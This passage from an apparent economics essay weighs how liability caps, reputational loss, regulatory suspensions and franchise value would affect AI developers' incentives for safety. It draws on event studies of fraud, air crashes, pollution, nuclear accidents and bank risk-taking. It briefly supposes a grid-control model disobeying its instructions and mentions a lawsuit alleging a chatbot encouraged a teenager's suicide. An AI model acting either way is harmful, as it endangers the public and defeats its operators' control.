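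Lock-ups, agreements not to sell shares for a set period after a public offering, delay such sales. Anthropic's lock-ups cover about 15.5 billion shares, including shares that holders of options, stock awards and convertible notes have yet to receive, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). But its current and former staff, and directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price, on the first day of trading.

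Four more releases between 15 December 2026 and 2 February 2027 will let holders sell about 1.3 billion more shares, and another 1.7 billion will follow after the company's annual results. By then, the restrictions will have ended on about a fifth of the total, and the remaining ones will end in stages over the following year. These figures are upper limits, and holders may keep their shares.

Staff at private companies can sell too. Current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors in October 2025. One ordinary reason to sell is that most people would rather not have nearly all their savings in their employer's shares. Pau reports in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that shares in the AI chip maker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its public offering, which hurt employees who had kept theirs.

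When an executive sells shares to another investor, the risk of a wipe-out passes from someone who may influence safety decisions to a buyer who probably can't. Victims will rarely be able to recover the proceeds of the sale, because that money never belonged to the company. By contrast, a bankruptcy court can sometimes claw back dividends that a failing company paid to its owners.

### What bank executives lost

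The top five executives at the investment bank Bear Stearns together took out about $1.4 billion in cash between 2000 and the bank's collapse in 2008, according to *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010). The top five at Lehman Brothers, which collapsed the same year, took out about $1 billion. Most of the money came from selling shares and the rest from bonuses, which the executives did not have to return when the banks failed. Many commentators had assumed that the executives lost nearly everything in the collapses.

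These sums were larger than the value of the shares the executives held at the start of 2000. The executives lost very large amounts in 2008, but over the whole period they came out well ahead. Executives who expect to take out that much money along the way have less reason to fear what happens to the shares they still hold.

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) examines the chief executives of 98 large American banks. On average they lost at least $30 million on their holdings during the crisis, and the median loss was more than $5 million. They had not sold shares in anticipation of the crisis. Banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with those of shareholders performed no better, and some evidence suggested they performed worse.

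The two studies are compatible, because executives can sell shares regularly for years and still hold many when a crisis arrives. The studies suggest different remedies, though. If the main problem is early selling, longer lock-ups, perhaps lasting years after an executive leaves, would help. But the chief executives Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied kept their shares and lost heavily, which suggests they had not seen the danger. Longer lock-ups would do little to change the behaviour of AI executives who were just as confident that their models were safe.

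## When a disaster destroys a company's value without a court judgment

How much a liability cap weakens deterrence depends largely on λ, the share of franchise value that a disaster would destroy even without a court judgment. No leading AI developer has yet caused a disaster, so the evidence must come from companies that defrauded people, crashed aircraft, polluted rivers or lost control of reactors and oil wells.

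Before any court rules, a company may lose its customers, staff, credit and suppliers. A regulator may order its product off the market, or a government may restrict the whole industry.

Customers, staff and lenders mostly consider what the accident implies for their own dealings with the company. Officials answer to the public, including the victims, so they may act even if every customer is satisfied.

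### Separating lost reputation from fines

Economists estimate reputational losses with event studies. They take the day on which the news broke, work out how the company's shares should have moved given what the rest of the market did, and treat any further fall as the effect of the news. They then subtract the fines, damages, legal fees and repair bills that investors could expect. The remainder is the reputational loss, R:

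R = fall in market value − expected legal costs − expected repair costs

Dividing the reputational loss R by franchise value F gives a rough estimate of λ. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, of which $90 billion is franchise value. On the day of an accident, the market rises by 1 per cent but the company's shares fall by 29 per cent, so the accident has cost its owners about $30 billion. If investors expect $12 billion of damages and $3 billion of repairs, the remaining $15 billion is reputational loss, and λ is about one sixth.

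The method has weaknesses. Researchers can't observe the penalties investors expected, so they usually use the ones that courts and regulators imposed later. News of misconduct often leaks out over years, so a two-day window catches only part of the reaction. R also includes anything the researchers didn't subtract, such as profits the company had been making from the misconduct.

### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

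Karpoff and Lott (1993) applied this method to 132 cases of alleged or actual corporate fraud between 1978 and 1987. The companies lost $60.8 million of market value on average, and fines, restitution and other legal costs made up 5.5 per cent of that, according to the University of Washington, Karpoff's university. Karpoff and Lott attributed the rest to lost sales and higher costs.

The 94.5 per cent figure is the reputational share of the loss, not λ, and the loss itself may have been a small part of the company's value. For a company worth $5 billion, a reputational loss of $57 million would be little more than 1 per cent of its value.

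Fraud can still destroy a whole company if its business depends entirely on trust. In early 2002, Karpoff gave the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whose clients paid it to vouch for their accounts. Many of them left before a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice over its work for Enron. Almost nothing remained of the firm when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

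Air crashes also harm customers, but airlines lose much less. Mitchell and Maloney (1989) studied 56 fatal accidents between 1964 and 1987. In the 34 cases where the pilot was at fault, the airline's shares fell about 2.3 per cent over two days, or roughly $31 million in 1990 dollars. Insurance covered most of the direct costs, so investors were mainly reacting to expected future losses. Higher insurance premiums explained a third to a half of the fall. The fall was about half as large in the other 22 cases, although the difference could be due to chance.

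Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) studied bookings as well as share prices. After the United States deregulated air travel in 1978, an airline that had a fatal accident lost about 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic, though this estimate was barely distinguishable from zero. Travellers already know that aircraft occasionally crash, so they may learn little about a particular airline from one more crash. Customers would probably learn more from the first AI disaster, because they would have no earlier ones to compare it with.

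Pollution is a better comparison for most AI disasters, because the victims are usually strangers to the company. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that shareholders' losses were about as large as the legal penalties, and concluded that polluters are disciplined mainly by the law. They studied 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured share returns over two days, according to an article of the same title by the investment manager Mirova. The first report of an allegation reduced a company's share value by 1.69 per cent on average.

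Where the penalties were known, fines and damages averaged $13.2 million, and the cost of cleaning up or complying with the law averaged $93.6 million. When cases that first reached the press at settlement were excluded, damage to reputation accounted for about a fifth of the fall in share value, but that portion was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Share value fell more at companies that later paid larger fines, while the type of harm made no clear difference.

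*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer data. Share prices fell by less than in the earlier analysis, and the reputational penalty was still insignificant on average, even though public concern about the environment has grown since 2000.

One objection is that these studies compare different offences, measured in different ways. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, compared harm to customers or investors with harm to third parties within one study of British financial regulation. Investors normally learned of the offence and the penalty together, from the regulator's announcement. On average the reputational loss was almost nine times the financial penalty, but only companies that had wronged their customers or investors suffered it. When a company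 had harmed third parties, its shares, if anything, rose slightly when the fine was announced. Armour, Mayer and Polo argued in a VoxEU article that penalties should therefore be much greater for harm to third parties.

Their argument matters for a liability cap because a cap would lower the legal penalty for the kind of harm that markets seem to punish least. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to help design a pathogen that causes a pandemic. A law firm that uses the same model to review contracts has no new reason to doubt those reviews. If rival models could have given the criminal the same help, the firm also has little reason to switch.

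An airline loses about 2 per cent of its value after a crash. If the disaster destroyed the same share of the invented company's $950 billion franchise value, the owners would lose $19 billion. Damages under a $20 billion cap would bring their total loss to at most $39 billion, which is too small to justify any care in the care model.

An attack on infrastructure could produce a low or a high λ, depending on how the model was involved. If a criminal used a model to black out a city, power companies that used the same model for forecasting would have no new reason to distrust its forecasts. But if the blackout happened because a model running part of the grid disobeyed its instructions, every power company would wonder whether its own system might do the same. λ would be much higher in the second case, even if the number of victims were the same.

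These studies cover ordinary offences, for which the typical penalty was in the millions of dollars. We can't infer from them how customers would treat a company whose product had helped to kill a million people. Disgust alone might drive many away, so it is worth looking at the few industrial accidents large enough to threaten the company that caused them.

### Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon

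The table gives approximate figures for three of the best-known accidents. The falls in share value are before-and-after comparisons, so they also include other market movements.

| Accident and company | Fall in share value | Damages and other costs | Later recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 (General Public Utilities) | More than 70% by 1980, or about $800 million | $71 million of claims and legal costs, which insurers paid; clean-up of about $1 billion | Shares back above their old price by the late 1980s |
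| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 (BP) | 55% in ten weeks, or about $105 billion | About $65 billion before tax, of which roughly $15 billion was for responding to the spill | More than half of the fall regained by early 2011 |
| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 (TEPCO) | About 90% in three months, or ¥3 trillion | ¥21.5 trillion on a 2016 estimate, including about ¥12 trillion for compensation and decontamination | Shares at barely half their old price at their best in 2024 |

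Three Mile Island is the clearest example of owners losing heavily without paying damages. A reactor at the Pennsylvania plant partly melted, but little radiation escaped. The claims were far below the $560 million liability cap then in force, and insurance covered them. The plant's owner, General Public Utilities, still stopped paying dividends in 1980 and did not resume until 1987.

Lost trust among customers explains little of this, because they could not easily leave. The company had lost a nearly new reactor and had to buy electricity elsewhere. Its insurance covered only about $300 million of the clean-up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also kept the undamaged reactor next door shut until October 1985.

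Clean-up and repair costs complicate the comparison with AI. Economists subtract them to isolate the loss of reputation, but a cap on damages would not remove them, so here they belong with λ. An AI developer would have no melted fuel to remove, and most of its equipment would still work after a disaster, so it would avoid a large part of what General Public Utilities' owners lost.

Most of BP's lasting loss was legal. An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. By early February 2011 BP was still worth roughly $40 billion less than before the accident, and its 2010 accounts included a pre-tax charge of $40.9 billion for the spill. A rising oil price had helped the shares, and tax relief reduced the real cost of the charge, so there may have been a modest reputational loss too, although refiners had no reason to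 think BP's oil was worse than anyone else's. In June 2010 the company's value had been down by about $60 billion more, but most of that additional loss was recovered once the well stopped leaking and the likely bill became clearer.

BP also had a liability cap, but it did little to limit what the company paid. American law limited an offshore operator's liability for economic damage to $75 million, on top of clean-up costs, unless the operator had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. In June 2010 BP agreed with the White House to set aside $20 billion for claims, and it later waived the cap in court. It had leases, permits and a large American business to protect. A government can therefore get a company with valuable future profits to pay more than the law requires, and it might be able to do the same with an AI developer that needs official approval to release its models.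 But this depends on political pressure at the time, which neither owners nor victims can count on.

TEPCO, the Tokyo utility that ran Fukushima Daiichi, faced unlimited liability. An earthquake and tsunami had caused the accident, but the government refused to apply Japanese law's exception for exceptionally grave natural disasters. Compensation and decontamination alone cost more than three times TEPCO's market value before the accident, which was about ¥3.4 trillion. Liability by itself was enough to ruin the owners, so TEPCO's share price is little help in estimating λ.

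Kansai Electric, another Japanese utility, is a more informative case. It had no accident and owed the victims nothing, but it relied on reactors for close to half of its electricity. Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years, and Kansai Electric had to replace their output by burning expensive imported fuel. By the summer of 2012, its shares had lost more than half their value. That loss is a rough measure of how much value a company can lose from new restrictions alone.

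### When one company's accident costs them all

Trout describes how American nuclear operators realised after Three Mile Island that they were "hostages of each other". The public and politicians did not distinguish well-run plants from badly run ones, so every owner's profits depended on the most careless operator in the country. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did.

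Shared reputation gives each company too little reason to be careful, because its rivals bear part of the loss. Suppose five AI developers each have $1 trillion of franchise value, and an accident at one would destroy half of its own and a fifth of each rival's. Leaving damages aside, its owners would lose $500 billion and the rivals' owners a combined $800 billion. In the care model, a company that counts only its own loss accepts a 0.2 per cent chance of an accident. If it also counted its rivals' losses, it would spend about $960 million more on precautions and reduce the chance to 0.08 per cent.

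The operators responded by policing each other. In 1979 they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades them and shares good practice. They also formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures only the institute's members and considers the institute's inspections when setting premiums. The institute relies mainly on peer pressure, but Trout recounts how it got a plant owner's two top executives removed by passing damning information to the federal regulator.

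Trout considers the result unusually successful self-regulation, though it depended on a regulator that could revoke licences and might tighten the rules at any time. American operators had been required to share the cost of large accidents since 1975, but they created the institute only after seeing one damage the whole industry.

AI developers might do no better before their first disaster. They have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling the nuclear institute. Competitors have trouble trusting each other, and antitrust law makes them wary of agreements.

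Even well-intentioned developers could fail to protect their shared reputation. If each of five developers has a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly judging a dangerous model safe, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases such a model is about 23 per cent. With ten developers, it is about 40 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Trout proposes requiring developers to buy insurance through a mutual they own together, so that each has a say in how the others behave.

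An accident does not always hurt rivals. Borenstein and Zimmerman found little evidence that a crash changed other airlines' demand or profits. Travellers could still fly with another airline, and regulators rarely grounded an entire industry. If an AI disaster looked like one company's fault, rivals might gain its customers and would have no financial reason to help it improve. Rivals are more likely to suffer, as in the nuclear industry, if the public blames the technology.

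### When a government stops the product

The crash of an American Airlines DC-10 in Chicago in May 1979, which killed 273 people, helps to separate customers' reactions from regulators'. Chalk (1986) reports that shares in the plane's manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, fell by about 10 per cent in four days, and by another 10 per cent when the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every DC-10. Karels (1989) found that the grounding cost American Airlines 5.3 per cent of its share value and other airlines with DC-10s 2.9 per cent, while airlines without any were unaffected.

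Passengers seem to have reacted less: Barnett and LoFaso (1983) compared bookings on 18 routes in the six months before and after the crash and found no systematic move away from the DC-10. McDonnell Douglas recovered some of its loss because investigators came to suspect poor maintenance rather than the design. Estimates of the net fall in its value range from about zero to 22 per cent, depending on the dates chosen.

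Anthropic has already had a similar experience, although there had been no accident and no court had found that it had done anything wrong. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Officials lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing their national security concerns, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Customers began to regain access the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

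The interruption did no visible lasting damage to Anthropic's value, which rose from $965 billion in June to $1.75 trillion in November. The company was still private in June, so it had no public share price to show how investors reacted at the time.

The direct cost was probably small in any case, since Anthropic could still sell its older models. Even if the order had stopped all its sales for 19 days, Anthropic would have lost about $3.5 billion of revenue at its third-quarter rate, which is less than 0.4 per cent of $965 billion.

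A suspension after a real disaster could last much longer. At a 10 per cent return, delaying all of a company's excess profits by one year reduces their present value by about 9 per cent. Anthropic, with $1.5 trillion of franchise value, would lose about $136 billion. If its models stayed off the market for six and a half years, as long as the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut, the loss would be about 46 per cent, or $690 billion.

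This calculation assumes the profits will still be there when the company returns. That might be roughly true if the whole industry had to stop. But if only one developer had to stop, its rivals would take its customers and build better models in the meantime, and λ could approach 1 within a year or two. Commitments to pay for computing would add to the loss in both cases. Suspending only the careless developer therefore deters its owners more than suspending the whole industry would, and it spares the careful companies.

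For harm to strangers, λ therefore depends heavily on what officials decide. Lawmakers who wanted a liability cap could raise λ by requiring a long suspension after any catastrophe that a developer had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. The threat would be weaker if owners expected the government to relent because it needed the models.

Trout argues that a regulatory backlash and a government rescue are to some extent alternatives, so a developer that expects a rescue should worry less about a backlash. Japan, however, both shut the reactors and kept TEPCO in business, paying ¥1 trillion in 2012 for a majority of the votes.

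### What lawsuits reveal

So far λ has measured a loss separate from anything that happens in court. But customers and regulators can only punish carelessness they know about, and they may learn of it from a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan points out that a victim who has to prove negligence has good reason to investigate a developer's safety procedures, internal arguments and decisions to accept risk, and to publicise the findings. In the car industry, private lawsuits have helped start recalls.

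Lawsuits against OpenAI offer an early example. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, claims that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch before Google did. Several other complaints make similar allegations. If a court confirmed them, business customers and regulators would learn that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing, which they could not infer from the death alone.

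A liability cap could therefore reduce λ as well as the damages. With less money to win, lawyers would spend less on investigations. If strict liability came with the cap, as in the nuclear bargain, victims would not need to prove fault, and evidence of it might never come out. Suppose the invented company has a $20 billion cap and λ is 0.3, so its owners would lose $305 billion in a disaster. If fewer revelations reduced λ to 0.2, they would lose $210 billion, and in the care model the chance of an accident would rise from 0.33 to 0.48 per cent.

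Ramakrishnan doubts that this effect is decisive. Victims would still look for evidence of serious wrongdoing, because it can lead to punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. This argument is weaker if the cap also covers punitive damages.

Ramakrishnan also cites research suggesting that companies fear the reputational harm from litigation more than the money they might have to pay. But one of the studies cited, by Karpoff and Lott, is about fraud, where the victims often did business with the company. The pollution studies give much less reason to expect similar reputational harm when a developer's victims are strangers.

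The size of the disaster also matters, because when one person dies, a lawsuit may be the only serious investigation. After Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon, presidents appointed commissions that questioned the companies and published their findings within about nine months, long before most of the litigation ended. If a government did the same after an AI catastrophe, and could compel the developer to hand over its test results and internal messages, customers and regulators would depend much less on victims' lawyers to learn what went wrong.

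## Whether firms with more to lose take fewer risks

The care model predicts that owners who would lose more in a disaster will spend more to prevent one. Economists have tested this idea mostly on banks, which are numerous, publish detailed accounts and fail often enough to study.

### Why banks are a useful comparison

Deposit insurance protects a bank's owners much as a liability cap would protect a developer's. If a bank fails, the insurer repays its depositors, so they have little reason to demand higher interest from a risky bank or move their money elsewhere. The owners can therefore fund a risky loan with cheap deposits. They keep the profit if the borrower repays, and if the loan ruins the bank, the insurer bears much of the loss. Under a liability cap, a developer's owners would likewise keep all the profit from a risky model, while its victims bore any harm above the cap.

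According to the franchise value hypothesis, the owners of a valuable bank will refuse such gambles because failure would cost them the bank's future profits. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, express this as a simple condition. A prudent bank earns a profit of π_P every year. A bank that gambles expects to earn more this year, π_G, but has only a chance θ of surviving until next year. If V is the value of a prudent bank and δ is what a dollar next year is worth today, the bank will stay prudent as long as

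π_G − π_P ≤ (1 − θ)δV

The left side is the extra profit from gambling for one year. The right side is the chance of failure multiplied by the franchise value that failure would destroy.

Suppose a prudent bank earns $1 billion a year above a normal return. At a 10 per cent discount rate, these excess profits from next year onwards are worth $10 billion today. A gamble that adds $300 million to this year's expected profit but brings a 5 per cent chance of failure would cost the owners an average of $500 million in future profits, so they refuse it. If competition halves the excess profits, the expected cost falls to $250 million and the gamble becomes worth taking.

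Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz used the model to question a common remedy, making owners put more of their own money into the bank. This gives owners more to lose immediately, but it also makes banking less profitable and so reduces franchise value. The second effect can be larger. Compulsory insurance for AI developers could have the same drawback. A premium of $200 million a year would reduce franchise value by about $2 billion, which is trivial for Anthropic but a third of the value of a developer worth $6 billion.

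Deposit insurance pays out only when a bank has failed, and by then its owners have usually lost the business. But an AI developer might survive a disaster, especially if a cap limited the damages it owed. A bank is therefore like a developer whose λ is close to 1. Studies of banks are evidence about whether owners protect a business that a bad bet would destroy, but not about whether an AI disaster would destroy the developer.

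### Evidence that valuable banks are more careful

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. State and federal laws had long sheltered banks from competition, for example by restricting where they could open branches. From the 1950s to the 1970s, deregulation and new competitors reduced banks' franchise value. In the 1980s, an average of almost 100 American banks failed each year, the highest rate in half a century.

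To test whether the two were connected, Keeley examined 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) between 1970 and 1986. He measured risk by the interest rate they paid on large certificates of deposit and by their capital, the owners' money in the bank, as a share of assets at market prices. Large certificates of deposit are fixed-term deposits often too big for deposit insurance to cover in full, so their holders have reason to demand more interest from a risky bank. Banks with a higher franchise value paid lower interest and had more capital relative to their assets.

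The interest rates are more persuasive evidence than capital at market prices, because a rise in franchise value raises the market value of a bank's shares, and therefore that capital, even if the bank does nothing differently.

Demsetz and colleagues studied more than 100 bank holding companies over a later period, 1986 to 1994, using 938 yearly observations. They measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from week to week. An increase in franchise value equal to 1 per cent of a bank's assets was associated with about 3.6 per cent less risk. A bank whose franchise value was 5 per cent of its assets would therefore be about 18 per cent less risky than a similar bank with none. If the bank with none had the sample's average annual volatility of 33 per cent, the other bank's would be about 27 per cent.

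The study measured franchise value at the start of each year and risk over the year that followed, which makes it less likely that risk was driving franchise value. When it compared each bank only with itself at other times, the effect was slightly smaller, at 2.9 per cent.

Banks with a high franchise value had more capital, measured at book value, and spread their loans more evenly across types of borrower. But they did not lend less overall, or make fewer of the riskier loans to businesses. If AI developers behaved similarly, a larger stake might lead them to add safeguards around their models without making them less willing to build dangerous ones.

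Franchise value reduced the risks that all banks share about as much as it reduced risks peculiar to one bank. Owners might worry less about shared risks, because the government is more likely to help when many banks are in trouble at once. The finding is therefore some evidence that the hope of a rescue does not cancel the deterrent, although the data come from years without a crisis on the scale of 2008.

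### A natural experiment in Texas

These studies use a bank's share price in measuring both its franchise value and its risk. Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, points out that share prices tend to become more volatile after they fall. A fall therefore lowers a bank's apparent franchise value and raises its apparent risk, even if the bank has made no new decisions. The share price also includes the value of the government's guarantee, which is worth most to the riskiest banks.

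Gan instead used an outside event that changed banks' incentives, the Texas property crash of the 1980s. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and a new tax law made property a less attractive investment. By the end of 1987, house prices in Houston were more than 30 per cent below their 1984 level. The crash wiped out the current profits of the state's thrifts, lenders that specialised in home mortgages.

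Theory predicts that lenders in this position with good prospects will take as little risk as they can, so that they survive to enjoy them, while those with poor prospects will gamble because they have little to lose. Gan used local competition to estimate each thrift's franchise value, since thrifts with few local competitors could expect better profits.

As predicted, the thrifts' levels of risk moved further apart after the crash, those with less franchise value were more likely to increase their risk, and the link between franchise value and caution became stronger. Even if the estimates of this link were somewhat wrong, the estimated change in it should be reliable as long as the errors were similar before and after the crash.

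This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because Gan compared lenders that had suffered the same shock but had different future profits to protect. It also suggests that future profits matter most when a company is in trouble. Two developers that run short of money after an AI downturn might therefore behave very differently if only one still expects a profitable recovery.

González, in *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives*, found a similar pattern among 251 banks in 36 countries. Banks under tighter regulatory restrictions had lower franchise values and stronger incentives to take risks. Regulation can therefore raise franchise value, as limits on competition did in Keeley's account, or lower it by closing off profitable business.

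### Evidence against the hypothesis

Other researchers have found weaker evidence of this effect, or none. Gan's review of the earlier literature cites two studies whose results depended on the years studied (Saunders and Wilson, 1996; Galloway and colleagues, 1997) and a third in which well-capitalised banks did not choose risks as the hypothesis predicts (Gorton and Rosen, 1995).

More recent data suggest the opposite. In a large sample of American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023, De Nicolò (2025), *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, found that banks with a higher franchise value went on to have less capital and a higher risk of insolvency. De Nicolò therefore rejects the hypothesis that franchise value discourages risk-taking for this period. An earlier version of the research, DeNicolo’ and Zotova (2022), *Bank Risk and Bank Rents*, covered 1,136 listed banks in 25 advanced economies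 between 1985 and 2017. Once a bank's market value exceeded roughly the book value of its assets, further increases in value predicted more risk.

De Nicolò's conclusions are the opposite of those of Demsetz and colleagues, even about capital. The two studies use different measures of risk and mostly different years. The source of franchise value may explain part of the disagreement. De Nicolò found that franchise value rises with government guarantees as well as with a bank's power over prices. A bank that investors expect the government to rescue can have valuable shares, little capital and a high risk of failure.

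De Nicolò accepts that, in standard models of a bank, owners with more to lose have a reason to avoid risk, but other forces can outweigh it. In the 2022 version, the hypothesis held in these models only if banks' excess profits were unrealistically high.

A Tobin's q that would be unrealistic for a bank may be normal for an AI developer. The average bank studied by Demsetz and colleagues had a q of 1.02, and the highest had 1.22. On the rough figures used earlier, Anthropic's is about 7. The incentive to avoid risk could therefore be much stronger at Anthropic than at any bank, but no one has observed how a bank with that much to lose behaves.

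### How a valuable business can pay for larger risks

Some of the companies that lost most in 2008 had very profitable businesses to protect. Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2019) describe three in *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking*. The Swiss bank UBS earned more than 30 per cent a year on the capital in its wealth-management business. It built up a large portfolio of credit derivatives in just two years, then lost over $50 billion in 2008 and needed a rescue. Washington Mutual had a profitable business serving consumers and small firms but lost $22 billion on subprime mortgages. The insurer AIG, one of only three American companies with the top credit rating, lost more than $100 billion.

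Martynova and colleagues explain this with a model in which a bank chooses the size of its gamble. The bank has a safe core business that it cannot easily expand, such as managing the money of long-standing clients. It can also borrow to make side investments, which it can expand but which earn less per dollar. Lenders will lend more to a bank with a more profitable core business, so it can make larger side investments. Larger side investments increase the owners' gain if a risky one succeeds, while the most they can lose is still the core business.

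For example, suppose a bank's core business is worth $10 billion and lenders will advance $20 billion for side investments. After interest, a safe investment earns 0.5 per cent, while a risky one has a 95 per cent chance of earning 2 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of losing everything. The owners expect to end up with $10.1 billion if they choose the safe investment and $9.9 billion if they don't, so they choose the safe one.

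Now suppose the core business doubles in value to $20 billion. If the bank still borrowed only $20 billion, its owners would have a stronger reason to choose the safe investment, as the franchise value hypothesis predicts. But if lenders now offer $100 billion, the safe investment leaves the owners with $20.5 billion on average and the risky one with $20.9 billion. They choose the risky one, although it loses $3.1 billion on average once the lenders' losses are included. With these numbers, the owners do better with the risky investment when the side investments exceed about three and a half times the value of the core business.

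Three large failures can't show that profitable banks generally took more risk, because many profitable banks avoided such losses. A simpler explanation is that the managers did not see the danger. Martynova and colleagues doubt this, citing evidence that mortgage lenders knew about the risks and that prices partly reflected them. But the bank chief executives who kept their shares and lost heavily in 2008 seem to have been surprised, and mortgage lenders may have known more than the executives of a bank that bought the resulting securities.

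The argument about scale applies to AI whether or not it correctly explains the 2008 financial crisis. High expected profits helped Anthropic raise large sums from investors and commit to spending far larger sums on computing. If larger models can do more harm, the same expected profits increase both what the owners could lose and the damage an accident could do. Alphabet resembles the banks in the model even more closely, because its long-established advertising business helps pay for its AI models.

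*Does Competition Make Banks More Risk-Seeking?* (Arping, 2014) describes another way high profits can encourage risk. A bank with wide profit margins can absorb more bad loans before it fails. It would lose more by failing, but failure is also less likely, so the bank may be less careful. In Arping's model, the wider margins always outweigh any loss of care, so the more profitable bank fails less often even if it makes riskier loans.

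That helps depositors, who lose only if the bank fails. It would help third parties harmed by an AI model much less. A rich developer might survive a $50 billion accident that would close a poorer one, but the accident would do just as much damage. If being able to survive such an accident made the developer less careful, the public would be worse off.

### Polluters close to bankruptcy

Pollution usually harms strangers, as an AI disaster would, but it is hard to separate the effect of lost future profits on a polluter from the effect of lost cash.

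In *Down the Tubes*, Ohlrogge (2023) followed about 350 American companies that had permits to release limited amounts of pollutants into public waters and later went bankrupt. Ohlrogge matched each of their plants with five similar plants whose owners did not go bankrupt. As bankruptcy approached, a company's plants became about 50 per cent more likely to exceed their limits than they had been four or more years before it. Serious violations, in which a plant released at least twice the permitted amount, rose by about 75 per cent in the last two years before bankruptcy.

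After the companies filed for bankruptcy, violations quickly fell back to their earlier level. They stayed low at companies that reorganised and left bankruptcy, so supervision by a judge cannot fully explain the drop. When companies sold plants instead, the buyers usually ran them with fewer violations. The new owner of one pulp mill in Maine, for example, made repairs that previous owners had put off.

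The fall in violations fits the idea that owners with more to lose are more careful. In bankruptcy, creditors often take over ownership from shareholders who had almost nothing left to lose, and the creditors have a valuable business to protect. Fines for new violations are also paid before most older debts, which gives creditors another reason to prevent violations.

But bankruptcy also gives a company cash by letting it stop paying old debts and take out new loans. Some of the companies told the court that they needed those loans to meet environmental rules. The companies with the least capital and the least cash deteriorated most before filing. After filing, only a shortage of cash had a statistically significant link to improvement. Cohn and Deryugina's study of spills and Evans and Gilpatric's model also suggest that cash matters.

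Ohlrogge's study therefore measures the effect of financial distress, not of future profits alone. For AI, it is most relevant to a developer that has fallen behind and is running out of money. An early bankruptcy might make such a company safer by bringing in new money and owners with something to lose. The study provides little evidence on whether a developer worth $1.75 trillion takes more care than one worth $500 billion.

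### Changes in who pays

Some researchers have studied laws that changed how much of a loss a company bears. A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas drillers to buy insurance against environmental damage they could not pay for themselves, or to post a bond. Insurers based premiums partly on each driller's safety record. Boomhower (2019) compared small drillers, which could often escape large bills through bankruptcy, with large ones, which could not.

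According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers broke water-protection rules noticeably less often after the law took effect, while large drillers' violations hardly changed. Many small drillers produced less, and those with the worst records left the market, so production moved to larger companies that broke fewer rules.

Boomhower's comparison is mainly about present assets, although large drillers probably also had more future profits to lose. It suggests that any future profits the small drillers expected were not enough to make them careful. This is unsurprising, since a small driller sells the same oil as everyone else at a price it can't influence, and so has little franchise value. The insurance rule would probably have less effect on the behaviour of a developer that already has a lot to lose.

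Another legal change, closer to a liability cap, came when the US Supreme Court made it harder for regulators to pursue a parent company for pollution by an insolvent subsidiary. As Ohlrogge recounts, Akey and Appel (2021) found that the affected companies' environmental performance then got worse. The ruling limited how much of a parent's wealth was at risk but left its other businesses and their expected profits alone, and those profits did not prevent the decline.

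This is what the earlier formula for a cap predicts when λ is low, as it seems to be for polluters.

Creditors can react to such changes too. In earlier work, Ohlrogge studied a court decision that in effect moved environmental claims ahead of other debts in bankruptcy. Lenders then wrote loan agreements that let them monitor borrowers' environmental performance more strictly, and the borrowers adopted safer practices. The decision made lenders worry about accidents without increasing the future profits that the borrowers' owners had to protect.

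### Airlines and nuclear plants

Rose (1990) found that less profitable American airlines had worse safety records, particularly among smaller carriers. Golbe (1986) had found no relationship between airlines' profits and safety. Even if Rose is right, studies of current profits cannot show whether profitable airlines are safer because they have more money for maintenance or because they have better prospects to protect. Profits also vary for reasons that have little to do with franchise value, such as fuel prices.

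Feinstein (1989) found no evidence that American nuclear plants broke more safety rules as their owners' credit ratings got worse. This is a test of financial distress, and its result is the opposite of Ohlrogge's. Ohlrogge suggests that compulsory insurance may explain the difference, because insurers charge riskier plants more. A regulator that inspects every plant and can shut it down would have a similar effect.

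Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied how electricity deregulation affected reactor safety. When states deregulated, around half of American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power at market prices. Hausman compared these reactors with those that utilities kept, before and after the sales. She found that safety did not deteriorate, and improved on some measures, although critics had feared that the new owners would neglect it to increase their profits.

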